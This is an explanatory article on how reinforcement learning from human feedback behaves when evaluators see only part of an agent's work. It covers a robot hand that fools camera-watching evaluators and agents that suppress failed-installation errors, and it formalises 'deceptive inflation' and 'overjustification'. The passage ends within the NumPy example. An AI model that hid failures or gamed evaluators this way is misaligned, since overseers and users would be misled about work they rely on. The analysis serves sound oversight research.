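# Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback When Evaluators See Only Part of What an Agent Did

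## Human feedback and what evaluators can see

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of what the systems do, instead of on a formula for success written by a programmer. Developers use it for goals that people can recognise more easily than define, and it became widely known through ChatGPT. The training signal comes from the judgments of an evaluator, a person or automated grader, who can judge only what they see. AI agents now do much of their work in files, terminals and web pages that nobody is watching, so feedback on that work rewards what the evaluator believes the agent did.

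OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the standard example, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched pairs of short videos of its attempts and picked the better one. The hand ended up between the camera and the ball, where it only appeared to be grasping the ball, and the evaluators approved. OpenAI fixed the problem without changing the learning algorithm, by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could estimate depth.

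The agent did not need to know what a camera is to learn this behavior. It tried many movements during training, which reinforced the ones evaluators approved of, and they approved when the hand was in front of the ball. Scott Emmons, who has worked on the theory of such failures, made the same point to Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. He and his co-authors assume that the agent learns by trial and error, and do not claim that it reasons about the evaluator's mind.

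### Agents, policies and returns

An agent is a system that acts in an environment over a series of steps. At each step, it takes an action that may change the environment's state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Lambert (2025) illustrates these terms with a thermostat in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The state is the room's temperature, and the action is to switch the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. One policy is to switch the heater on below 70°F and off at 70°F or above. A thermostat that starts out switching at random can learn a similar policy by trial and error.

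A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one task, so here one evening of temperatures and switchings. Its return, written G, is the sum of the rewards along the way:

G(s) = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Here s is the whole trajectory, s₀, s₁ and so on are its successive states, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. With γ at 1, an evening with seven readings in the comfortable range has a return of 7. The same policy produces different trajectories on different evenings because of chance events, such as someone opening a window. The average return under a policy π is its true objective, J(π). For example, a policy with a return of 7 on half its evenings and 9 on the rest has a J of 8. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher J.

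The same terms apply to agents built on language models. *E-valuator* (2025), a paper on checking such agents while they work, defines the trajectory as the user's prompt followed by each action and what the environment looked like after it. A coding agent's trajectory might include two hundred commands and their outputs, but the user typically reads only the message at the end.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

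A thermostat's reward function fits on one line, but a backflip's is harder to specify. OpenAI's staff spent two hours writing one for a simulated robot, and they judged the resulting backflip less elegant than one learned from about 900 human comparisons. The comparisons took one evaluator less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice.

In the experiments of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the research paper behind OpenAI's post, contractors compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, taking three to five seconds on the average query. They gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. That is far too little to steer the training directly, so the researchers fitted a reward model, a neural network that assigns rewards to behaviour so that the clips' total rewards predict which one people prefer. The reward model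 can then score the rest of the behaviour, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible. The 2017 system ran all three steps at once, so new behaviour kept producing new clips to compare.

For language models, developers first train the model on example answers, then collect comparisons between its answers, fit a reward model to those comparisons and use it to train the language model further. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final training, according to Lambert. A penalty usually keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on automatic checks in fields such as mathematics, where a program can verify the answer.

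Lambert points out that in the usual chatbot setup, a single prompt and a single answer make up the entire episode, and the answer does not change the world or determine the next prompt. An evaluator who has read the answer has therefore seen everything the model did, but this is no longer true once the model starts running commands.

### The choice rule

To learn returns from choices, a developer needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, also known as the Bradley-Terry model. An evaluator who compares trajectories s and s′ prefers s with probability

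P(s ≻ s′) = σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The positive number β measures how sensitive the evaluator's choice is to the difference between the two returns. When the returns are equal, the evaluator chooses each trajectory with probability 1/2. As the gap widens, the evaluator becomes more likely to choose the trajectory with the higher return.

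Suppose a successful grasp is worth 3 to the evaluator and a hand that stops short of the ball is worth 1, with β at 1. The difference is 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the evaluator picks the grasp about 88 times in 100. A less discerning evaluator, with β at 0.25, picks it about 62 times in 100. If the two trajectories were worth 103 and 101, the probabilities would be the same, because the formula uses only the difference.

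The rule implies that the chance of a mistake falls toward zero as the gap grows, but human raters keep making mistakes at some constant rate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* therefore adds a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of a correct choice at 95%.

### What comparisons reveal when nothing is hidden

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) worked out how much a developer could learn from an unlimited supply of such choices when evaluators see whole trajectories. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), the theoretical study that Emmons co-wrote, expressed the answer in terms of the return G, which the choice probabilities determine up to an additive constant.

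The proof is short. With unlimited data, the developer sees every pair of trajectories compared again and again, and so knows each choice probability exactly. The sigmoid never gives the same output for two different inputs, so the developer can run it backwards:

G(s) − G(s′) = (1/β) ln(P / (1 − P)), with P short for P(s ≻ s′).

With β = 1, a preference probability of 0.88 gives a return difference of 2, the difference we started with. If we choose one trajectory as a reference and repeat this calculation for all the others, we learn each one's return relative to the reference. Only the reference's own return remains unknown.

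The missing constant doesn't change which policy is best. If the learned return is too high by 100 on every trajectory, then J is too high by 100 for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If β is unknown too, the returns are also scaled by a positive factor, which doesn't change the ranking either. Comparisons under full observation are therefore enough to determine the optimal policy.

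Comparisons of whole trajectories don't determine the reward at each step. Suppose Φ assigns a number to each state and is zero wherever a trajectory ends. If we add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to every step's reward, the discounted sum of these additions over a trajectory is −Φ(s₀), because the other terms cancel in pairs. If Φ has the same value at every starting state, all returns shift by the same amount, so no comparison of whole trajectories can reveal the change. For example, one learned reward function might give the hand reward for approaching the ball and another only for closing on it, and both would fit the comparisons equally well as long as their totals differ only by a constant.

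Oddly, the result depends on the evaluator making mistakes. Suppose three outcomes, A, B and C, have returns of 3, 2 and 0. A faultless evaluator ranks them A, B, C, and would do the same if B were worth 1. But a policy that produces A half the time and C the other half averages 1.5, which is worse than a certain B at 2 and better than a certain B at 1, so a developer can't tell from the ranking alone which policy to prefer. The noisy evaluator's choices distinguish the two cases, because it chooses A over B 73% of the time when B is worth 2 and 88% of the time when B is worth 1 (again with β at 1). Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the precise form of the noise, and that other kinds of error would often not carry the same information.

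No one has unlimited data, and evaluators' errors don't follow the Boltzmann formula exactly. Lang and colleagues call the assumption false in practice but keep it because it is optimistic. The theorem should probably be read as a best case in which RLHF recovers everything it needs. If the method then fails when the only change is from a full view to a partial one, the partial view caused the failure.

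### What present agents leave out of sight

By default, evaluators see only part of what an agent did. Lang and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, whose users can click thumbs up or thumbs down without seeing the web content that the model read. OpenAI's privacy policy allows the company to train on that feedback. Their second example is Devin, a software agent that works in a complex programming environment, and they expect real cases to involve logs thousands of lines long.

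*A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on agent benchmarks, describes the usual setup when an agent converses with a user, in which only the agent that called a tool sees what it returns. If a booking system returns "no seats left", the user learns this only if the agent passes it on. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents' security, records processes, file changes and network traffic as well as tool calls, on the grounds that the reply text obscures what the agent did. An agent may also hand part of the job to sub-agents, which have their own trajectories and may report back only a result.

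Product design further limits what evaluators see. Early in 2026 a developer of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, explained on Hacker News under the name bcherny that the full paths of the files the agent reads now appeared only in a "verbose" mode, with more detail available by pressing a key. Anthropic's documentation describes an optional "Concise" style that gives the result first and omits the narration but keeps error reports and security warnings complete. In *From IDE to Black Box*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of the company's Antigravity tool complains that the agent can change several files and install dependencies without leaving a clear record to review. This is only one user's complaint, but it also describes a tool that shows less of the agent's work. There is a decent reason to hide detail, since few people want to read two hundred commands to learn that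 a bug is fixed.

A laboratory's own evaluators may see more of an agent's work than a customer does, because the laboratory may hold the full log. This difference matters when customers' reactions become the reward, as they do at some companies. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a coding agent that learns from live use. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, which dates the announcement to March 2026, the rewards reflect signals such as whether the user kept an edit or sent a dissatisfied follow-up, and an improved version can ship as often as every five hours. A user who keeps an edit has judged only the part of the work they looked at. Cursor warns that reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways that defeat its purpose, is especially acute in this setting.

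Automated graders can also miss part of what an agent did. *A Matter of TASTE* discusses a popular benchmark design that compares only the final state of the system with a target, so an agent can pass even if it took a needless or wasteful step. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) deliberately limits what some versions of its AI judge can see. One version cannot see the agent's reasoning or the code it ran, and another cannot inspect the screens or the files. Each judge is limited by the tools and evidence it receives rather than by an instruction to ignore information.

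### Not seeing, not having time, not understanding

Suppose an agent installs some software, and one line of a 4,000-line log shows that a driver failed to load. One evaluator may miss the failure because the agent's report leaves out the log. A second has the log but only five minutes to read it, and never reaches the line. A third reads the line carefully but doesn't know what it means. All three may approve the work, but the first needs a fuller record, the second needs more time, and the third needs expertise or an assistant who has it.

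Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) make similar distinctions in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They count missing information and careless mistakes as problems that better practice within RLHF could address, and tasks too hard for people to judge as a fundamental limit. They cite work by Saunders and colleagues in which evaluators of machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. They also note that a shortage of time or attention can have the same effect as partial observability. In Claude Code, for example, a key press shows the details, but a user who never presses it gives the same feedback as one who couldn't see them.

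Lang and colleagues model an evaluator who cannot see everything that happened. The policy has access to the full state of the environment, while the evaluator receives an observation, such as a log or a video. The evaluator forms a belief about which trajectories could have produced that observation and applies the Boltzmann rule to the returns they expect. The model fits a hurried evaluator reasonably well if we count only the lines they read as the observation. It fits less well when the evaluator sees the whole trajectory but doesn't understand it. The model allows the evaluator to hold a mistaken belief in that case, but a better view would not correct it.

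For the hand, a grasp worth 3 and a near miss worth 1 could look the same from the camera's position. Evaluators would then choose each equally often, and the inverted formula would give a difference of 0 instead of the true difference of 2.

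## How a partial view changes the objective that is learned

The near miss and the real grasp get the same learned return because the algorithm treats each choice as a judgment of the whole trajectory, but the evaluators judged only a video. Lang and colleagues describe this mismatch in general terms.

### Observation and belief

The observation function O maps each state to what the evaluator sees of it. For a whole trajectory s, O(s) is the resulting sequence of observations, such as a log. Several trajectories can produce the same log.

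The evaluator's belief after seeing an observation o is written B(s | o). It gives each trajectory s a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The return they expect is the average of G under that belief:

(B·G)(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) G(s)

The notation comes from treating B as a table with one row per observation and one column per trajectory, and multiplying it by the list of true returns. The evaluator then applies the Boltzmann rule to these expected returns:

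P(o ≻ o′) = σ(β((B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)))

The belief may come from careful Bayesian reasoning about which policies are likely and how the environment behaves, or it may be a hunch. The main results need only a set of probabilities for each observation.

### Two trajectories behind one log

In the paper's main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its graphics cards. The evaluator reads only the log. Installing the drivers earns a reward of 1, and a working CUDA adds 10. A failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5, and a further penalty applies if the agent suppressed the error message. The paper's experiments often set this further penalty to 1, so we will too.

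Suppose the log shows that the drivers installed correctly and contains nothing about CUDA. The agent either stopped after installing the drivers, which has a return of 1, or tried to install CUDA, failed and suppressed the error, which has a return of −5. An evaluator who thinks a suppressed failure is 10% likely expects a return of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, whichever happened.

| What the agent did | What the log shows | True return | Return the evaluator expects |
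|---|---|---|---|
| Installed drivers, stopped | Drivers installed | 1 | 0.4 |
| Installed drivers, failed at CUDA, suppressed the error | Drivers installed | −5 | 0.4 |
| Installed drivers, failed at CUDA, logged the error | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| Installed both | Both installed | 11 | 11 |

With β at 1, the evaluator prefers the log with no mention of CUDA to the log with the error about 99% of the time, since σ(4.4) is about 0.99. If they saw both failures in full, they would choose the suppressed one only 27% of the time.

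### What the algorithm infers

The algorithm receives these choices and assumes that the evaluator saw everything. It therefore recovers returns by running the sigmoid backwards, as it would under full observation. But the probability P that it starts from came from expected returns, so the calculation gives

(1/β) ln(P / (1 − P)) = (B·G)(O(s)) − (B·G)(O(s′)).

If we keep s′ fixed as the reference and let s vary, we get a return for every trajectory, up to the usual constant. Lang and colleagues call it the observed return:

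G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s))

This is the last column of the table. Its average over the trajectories that a policy π produces is the observed objective, J_obs(π), and reinforcement learning looks for a policy that maximises it. By the paper's Proposition 4.1, a policy is optimal according to RLHF if it maximises J_obs, given deterministic observations and unlimited comparisons.

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. A policy that always tries to install it and logs any error averages (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5 on both the true and observed objectives, because the evaluator is never misled. A policy that always tries but suppresses errors has a true average of (11 − 5)/2 = 3 and an observed average of (11 + 0.4)/2 = 5.7, so training selects it even though its true average is lower.

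*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a bound. It defines a policy's evaluation error as J_obs − J. If a policy wins on J_obs but falls short of the true optimum, its evaluation error must exceed the optimum's by at least the true value it loses. Here the loss is 0.5 and the difference in evaluation error is 2.7. The bound follows directly from the winner's J_obs being at least as high as the optimum's, but it is useful because it shows how much the evaluation errors must differ before a worse policy can win.

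### What each assumption does

The inversion is exact when observations are deterministic. Suppose instead that the evaluator reads a random sample of the agent's steps, so that one trajectory looks worth 4 half the time and 0 the other half. Compared with a trajectory that always looks worth 0, it wins 74% of the time, which the algorithm converts into a return of 1.05. Compared with one that always looks worth 4, it is assigned a return of 2.95. No single return fits both results, and neither equals the average of 2. Random spot checks therefore fall outside Proposition 4.1, although nothing suggests that they remove the underlying problem.

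Unlimited comparisons remove sampling error, but collecting more comparisons of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.4. The proposition describes the best policy under J_obs, and Emmons told Filan that he and his co-authors had not analysed how training would reach it. An agent can receive the reward for suppressing errors only if it happens to try doing so.

Lang and colleagues assume the agent sees the entire state, so it can act on facts the evaluator misses. This assumption is probably stronger than necessary. Filan suggested that the agent only needs a finer view than the evaluator's, and Emmons was sympathetic, but neither offered a proof. The CUDA example hardly uses the assumption, since the agent adds the suppression to its command before it knows whether the installation will fail.

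In the model, observations also depend only on the state of the environment, which excludes cases where the agent tells the evaluator what it did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, let the observation depend on the whole trajectory, including actions, as do Li and colleagues. The inversion still works because it requires only that each trajectory have one observation.

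The derivation also assumes that the algorithm can assign any return to each trajectory. The true return G is a sum of rewards for individual states, but G_obs may not be, because the evaluator judges the log as a whole. Many real reward models score each step separately, so they may be unable to represent G_obs exactly. Lang and colleagues fit one reward per state in their simulations, and the resulting policies in the CUDA example still switched where the theory predicted.

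The belief is the most artificial part, because nobody reads a log and assigns probabilities to every possible sequence of machine states, a limitation the paper acknowledges. Lang and Forré replace trajectories with features, the higher-level properties a person cares about. In our example, the features might be "drivers installed", worth 1, and "something broke unseen", worth −6. An evaluator whose belief is 1 in the first feature and 0.1 in the second again arrives at 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. This version also covers evaluators who see everything but misread it, such as someone who can't tell whether a proof is correct. Li and colleagues object that hand-specified beliefs don't carry over to open-ended agent tasks. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to correct for the belief, but the algorithm drifts toward G_obs even if nobody has specified the belief.

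*RLHS* (2025), a paper on collecting feedback with hindsight, makes a different criticism, which is that the model ignores effects on the user's utility after the interaction ends. For example, a suppressed CUDA failure might do its damage a week later, when the user's program won't run. The formalism could be made to include this by extending the trajectory through that week, but the evaluator would then be judging before the trajectory had ended, and so would still have only a partial view.

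### An evaluator who knows the policy

The analysis so far holds the evaluator's belief fixed while the policy changes. Lang and colleagues also consider an evaluator who knows the exact policy and how the environment behaves, and who reasons perfectly. For that evaluator, J_obs equals J.

One policy installs the drivers, then stops three times in four and ends in a suppressed CUDA failure once in four. An evaluator who knows these frequencies expects 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−5) = −0.5 from the silent log, which is also the policy's true average. The evaluator still rates the stop 1.5 too low and the hidden failure 4.5 too high, but these errors cancel on average because the stop is three times as common. In general, if the evaluator's probabilities for the trajectories behind each observation match their actual frequencies, averaging over observations gives the policy's average G.

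According to the paper, such an evaluator could give correct feedback without observing anything, by calculating the policy's expected return directly. No one can do this for a neural network with billions of parameters acting on the open internet, and during training the evaluator would have to repeat the calculation after every update.

Evaluators need more than good general judgment. In his conversation with Filan, Emmons gives the example of a robot that works in a room without a camera. The evaluator may have perfectly calibrated expectations about what robots do in such rooms and still be unable to give useful feedback on what this one did. In the CUDA case, 10% might be an accurate estimate of how often agents suppressed errors before training, but it is no longer accurate once training has selected an agent that always suppresses them.

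### Evaluators who don't follow the Boltzmann rule

Real people don't follow the Boltzmann rule exactly. Lang and colleagues reply that the Boltzmann assumption is optimistic, so problems in practice should be at least as bad as the ones they derive. Emmons agreed with Filan that it is "a generous assumption". Real choices are unlikely to reveal relative values as precisely as the Boltzmann rule implies, though Filan thought that asking people to choose between gambles might recover those values under weaker assumptions.

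The paper supports the reply with an example in which no choice rule works. An agent can aim for one of three outcomes, a, b or c, and the evaluator can't tell b from c. Aiming for a or b always succeeds, but aiming for c occasionally produces a. If a is worth 0, b is worth 1, c is worth 10, and aiming for c produces a 10% of the time, then aiming for c is best, with an average value of 9. But the learned reward must be the same for b and c. If it is higher than the reward for a, the agent aims for b, which produces the favoured observation every time. If it is lower, the agent aims for a. If the rewards are equal, the agent has no reason to prefer any of the three. The argument's only assumption about the evaluator is that the probabilities of choosing each side of a comparison add up to 1.

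Changing how people choose generally can't make up for what they fail to see, but this doesn't mean that real people always do worse than the model. For example, an evaluator who disliked silent logs on principle, and preferred even visible errors to them, would train the CUDA agent to log its errors. This is the right result, even though the evaluator's rule has nothing to do with expected returns. The assumption overstates how much information the feedback contains, so it usually, but not always, overstates how good the resulting policy will be.

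### Evaluators who revise their beliefs

Once the CUDA agent suppresses every error, each log that reports the drivers and omits CUDA conceals a failure. An evaluator who discovers this will raise the probability they assign to a hidden failure above 10%. At 5/6, the silent log is worth 1 − 6 × 5/6 = −4, the same as an admitted failure. Above 5/6, J_obs is higher for the agent that logs its errors, so the revised belief has corrected the objective.

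However, the evaluator needs some way to find out that the agent is hiding errors. A user who later tries to run a program that needs CUDA will discover whether it works. An evaluator who has only the logs will notice that error messages have become rare, and may conclude that the agent has improved. Even if evaluators learn to distrust silent logs, the correction may not last. Once the agent logs openly, silent logs stop appearing, so nothing sustains the suspicion. If the suspicion fades, hiding errors again earns more reward. A reward model adds a further delay because it reflects the beliefs evaluators held when they made the comparisons.

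Filan described this to Emmons as an equilibrium problem. If he thinks there is an 80% chance that the robot is deceptive, it will go out of its way to prove that it isn't, and if he thinks there is a 1% chance, it will deceive him. His belief is accurate only if it leads the robot to behave as he expects. Emmons said that he and his co-authors had discussed "strategically choosing B", which means choosing how the evaluator interprets observations based on the policy that will result, even if the interpretation is inaccurate. In some tasks this would mean deliberate paranoia. They had noticed the effect in the mathematics but had not analysed how learning would reach a good equilibrium, so it is still unknown whether experienced evaluators would settle on a helpful level of suspicion or keep adjusting to the agent's most recent behaviour.

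### Training without a reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO adjusts the language model directly so that, relative to the starting model, preferred answers become more probable and rejected ones less so. Removing the separate model that could learn the wrong return does not necessarily avoid the problem.

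DPO fits the same choice rule, but it replaces the learned return with a scaled log-ratio: a constant times the logarithm of a trajectory's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. With unlimited comparisons, these scaled log-ratios must reproduce the evaluator's choices, so their differences match the differences in G_obs. Lang and colleagues make the argument through inverse preference learning, a more general method by Hejna and Sadigh that includes DPO. This method converges to a policy that maximises an implicit reward fitted to the evaluator's judgments. When those judgments come from partial observations, the implicit return is G_obs.

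Suppose for simplicity that the agent chooses directly between a suppressed failure and a logged one, and that the constant is 1. The evaluator's choices imply a difference of 4.4 in favour of the suppressed failure, so DPO multiplies the odds of suppressing by e⁴·⁴, or about 81. Comparisons of the full trajectories would imply a difference of −1, so DPO would reduce those odds to about 37% of their starting value.

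DPO doesn't fully maximise J_obs, because it also penalises departures from the starting model. The same is true of ordinary RLHF when developers include such a penalty. A strong penalty keeps the agent closer to its original behaviour, including any tendency to log errors, but it also limits what the agent can learn from the comparisons that evaluators got right.

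## Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An agent that suppresses error messages can score higher on J_obs than one that logs them, because evaluators overrate its work. An agent can also score higher by removing evaluators' unwarranted doubts about its work, for example by printing long proof that an installation succeeded when the evaluator would rather have a short log. Lang and colleagues call the harmful versions of these behaviours deceptive inflation and overjustification. Their main theorem is that if partial observation causes training to select a suboptimal policy, that policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both.

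### Overestimation and underestimation

The definitions start from the gap between what a trajectory is worth and what the evaluator thinks it is worth. For a single trajectory s,

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

E⁺ is how much the evaluator overestimates a trajectory's return, and E⁻ is how much they underestimate it. At least one of them is always zero. In the CUDA example, an evaluator who thinks a hidden failure is 10% likely expects a return of 0.4 from a silent log. If the agent stopped after installing the drivers, the true return is 1 and E⁻ is 0.6. If it hid a failed attempt, the true return is −5 and E⁺ is 5.4.

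A policy's overestimation error, Ē⁺(π), is the average of E⁺ over the trajectories it produces, and its underestimation error, Ē⁻(π), is the average of E⁻. A policy can have both. For example, a policy that stops half the time and hides a failure the other half has an overestimation error of 2.7 and an underestimation error of 0.3.

In the simplest case, each piece of work is either right (worth 1) or wrong (worth 0), and the evaluator accepts or rejects it outright. The overestimation error is the share of all work that is wrong but accepted, and the underestimation error is the share that is right but rejected. The definitions extend these false positives and false negatives to work whose quality varies by degree.

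### Four ways to change an evaluator's estimate

A policy can raise or lower either error relative to some reference policy. Emmons gave Filan examples of two of these four changes, based on cleaning the house as a child. He could sweep the dirt under the furniture, or carry the broom through the living room so that his parents, who were watching television, would see him working. The table gives examples of the other two.

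| Change | Effect on the evaluator | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raise overestimation | Misleads | Sweep the dirt under the couch |
| Lower overestimation | Informs | Point out the dirt under the couch |
| Raise underestimation | Misleads | Clean a room but leave the bucket out, so that it looks unfinished |
| Lower underestimation | Informs | Carry the broom past your parents |

If the true value stays the same, J_obs goes up when overestimation rises or underestimation falls. Training therefore encourages the agent to hide its failures and draw attention to its work, and discourages it from disclosing failures, even though disclosure also informs the evaluator.

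Lang and colleagues define the two failures relative to a reference policy π_ref. A policy π shows deceptive inflation if

Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref).

It shows overjustification if

Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref).

Correcting an evaluator who underestimates an agent's work is usually fine, so the second condition for overjustification requires that the correction come with a loss of value under the true objective. The paper illustrates this with a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could report on last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser learns more about it, but they never get to the next steps.

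The term "overjustification" comes from psychology, which uses it for people losing their own motivation for a task once someone offers them an outside reward. The connection is loose because the paper's definition doesn't involve motivation.

### Why at least one failure must occur

The theorem compares a policy π that maximises J_obs with a truly optimal reference policy π*. If observations are deterministic, π is not truly optimal, and π* does not maximise J_obs, then π must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

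The proof takes a few lines. For any number x, max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x. If we let x be G_obs(s) − G(s), this gives E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s). Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

J_obs(π) = J(π) + Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π).

The same equation holds for π*. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

[Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π)] = [J_obs(π) − J_obs(π*)] + [J(π*) − J(π)].

Both brackets on the right are positive, since π looks better than π* but is worse, so at least one bracket on the left must be positive too. If the overestimation bracket is positive, π has more overestimation and a higher J_obs, which is deceptive inflation. If the underestimation bracket is positive, π has less underestimation and a lower J, which is overjustification.

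The theorem needs the condition that π* does not maximise J_obs, because it rules out ties. Suppose the agent can either stop after installing the drivers or attempt a CUDA installation that is certain to fail and hide the failure, and the evaluator never suspects concealment. The evaluator values both choices at 1, so training could settle on either. Hiding the failure has a true return 6 lower than stopping, but it is neither deceptive inflation, because its J_obs is no higher, nor overjustification, because the evaluator did not underestimate π*. The paper's appendix restates the theorem without this condition, and that version fails in this case.

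Apart from ties, the argument requires only that π looks better than another policy but is worse. It therefore applies to any two policies related in this way, however someone chooses between them. A customer who chooses between two coding agents by reading their logs faces the same trade-off. When Filan asked whether the result was specific to RLHF, Emmons suspected that it was more general but wanted to check the mathematics first, and a lemma in the paper's proof confirms his suspicion.

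The equation also yields the bound from Li and colleagues. The equation's left side is the evaluation error that π gains over π*, and this is at least as large as the true value that π loses. If the evaluator never misjudges a trajectory by more than 1, no policy can gain more than 2 in evaluation error, so π can't lose more than 2 in true value.

Without such a limit on the errors, the theorem does not show how large the loss is. It also does not show which of the two failures will occur, and that depends on the evaluator's beliefs.

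### Hiding a failed installation

In the CUDA task, the paper's Example A, an agent that has installed the drivers can stop, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try with error messages suppressed. It can also try without the drivers, but that always fails. Let p be the probability that the CUDA installation succeeds, q the probability the evaluator assigns to a silent log hiding a failure, and r the extra penalty for hiding one. The returns are 11 for success, 1 for stopping, −4 for a logged failure and −4 − r for a hidden one. The evaluator values a silent log at 1 − q(5 + r), because a hidden failure is 5 + r worse than stopping.

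With a success probability of 0.5, a suspicion of 0.5 and a penalty of 1, a silent log looks worth −2, and the policies compare as follows.

| After installing the drivers | J | J_obs | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Attempt CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attempt CUDA, suppress errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Suppressing errors has the highest J_obs, even though logging them has the highest true value. Suppression also has a higher overestimation error than logging, so it is deceptive inflation. It isn't overjustification, because logging has no underestimation error to reduce. Compared with logging, suppression has 0.5 less true value and 1.5 more evaluation error, so its J_obs is 1 higher.

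The two attempts have the same outcome when the installation succeeds, so only failures decide between them. A logged failure looks worth −4, and a hidden one looks worth 1 − q(5 + r). Hiding therefore wins as long as

q < 5/(5 + r).

With a penalty of 1, the threshold is the 5/6 found earlier, so an evaluator who thinks that four in five silent logs conceal a failure still trains the agent to hide its errors. The threshold is this high because an admitted failure scores so badly that a silent log scores better even when the evaluator sees only a small chance that the agent succeeded. The threshold falls as the penalty for concealment rises, to 50% at a penalty of 5 and 20% at a penalty of 20. It doesn't depend on the probability of success, although that probability affects how much the agent gains from hiding.

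At a penalty of 0, hiding has the higher J_obs at any suspicion below certainty. It does no harm, because the evaluator doesn't mind concealment itself, and the true value J is 3.5 for both attempts. Hiding still counts as deceptive inflation because it raises both the overestimation error and J_obs. Deceptive inflation therefore doesn't always mean that the evaluator has lost anything.

### When stopping looks like concealment

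The installation is worth attempting only if its probability of success exceeds 1/3. Suppose this probability is only 0.1, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. The penalty is still 1.

| After installing the drivers | J | J_obs | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −4.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Attempt CUDA, log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |
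| Attempt CUDA, suppress errors | −3.4 | −2.86 | 0.54 | 0 |

The best policy is to stop, but stopping produces the log that the evaluator distrusts. Training therefore selects a visible attempt, which fails nine times in ten and has an average true value of −2.5, 3.5 lower than stopping. The evaluator judges every outcome of this policy correctly, so there is less underestimation than with stopping. Since the policy also has a lower J, it shows overjustification. It does not show deceptive inflation, because the evaluator does not overestimate any outcome.

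A more trusting evaluator doesn't fix this. At a suspicion of 10%, stopping looks worth 0.4 and suppressing errors looks worth 1.46, though its true value is −3.4. No level of suspicion leads the agent to stop. An attempt with errors suppressed either fails and leaves the same log as stopping, or succeeds and earns far more approval, so it scores higher than stopping on J_obs whenever success is possible. The agent hides its failures when suspicion is below the threshold of 5/6 and leaves them visible when it is above.

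In the 10% case, the policy also meets the definitions of both deceptive inflation and overjustification. Underestimation error falls from 0.6 with stopping to zero with hiding, and true value falls by 4.4. Calling this overjustification is odd, since an agent that conceals its failures has justified nothing. The label applies because the definition requires only that underestimation and true value both fall, not that the agent lost value by informing anyone.

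Both labels also depend on the choice of reference policy. Emmons told Filan that the team had considered letting users of the definitions choose any reference, but decided that this gave users too much power to change what the definitions meant. The tables show why. With even odds of success and a suspicion of 0.5, suppressing errors is deceptive inflation relative to stopping, even though it leaves the evaluator better off by 2. The wasteful visible attempt in the second table shows neither failure relative to an agent that tries to install CUDA without the drivers, which is worth −5. Using the truly optimal policy as the reference avoids these results, but nobody knows that policy outside a worked example.

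### Proving that NumPy is installed

Example B reverses the meaning of a silent log. The agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. With default settings, the NumPy installer prints a message only if it fails. With verbose logging, it also prints a long record when it succeeds, which the evaluator dislikes reading. The evaluator values a quiet success at 6, a verbose success at 6 − r, skipping NumPy at 1 and a failed installation at 0, where r is the penalty for the long record. A log that mentions only Python could mean a quiet success or no attempt. If the evaluator assigns probability t to a quiet success after seeing this log, its expected value to them is 1 + 5t.

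With a penalty of 1 for verbosity and a success probability of 0.5, the three policies compare as follows.

| After installing Python | J | J_obs at trust 0.9 | J_obs at trust 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip NumPy | 1 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Install with default logging | 3 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Install with verbose logging | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

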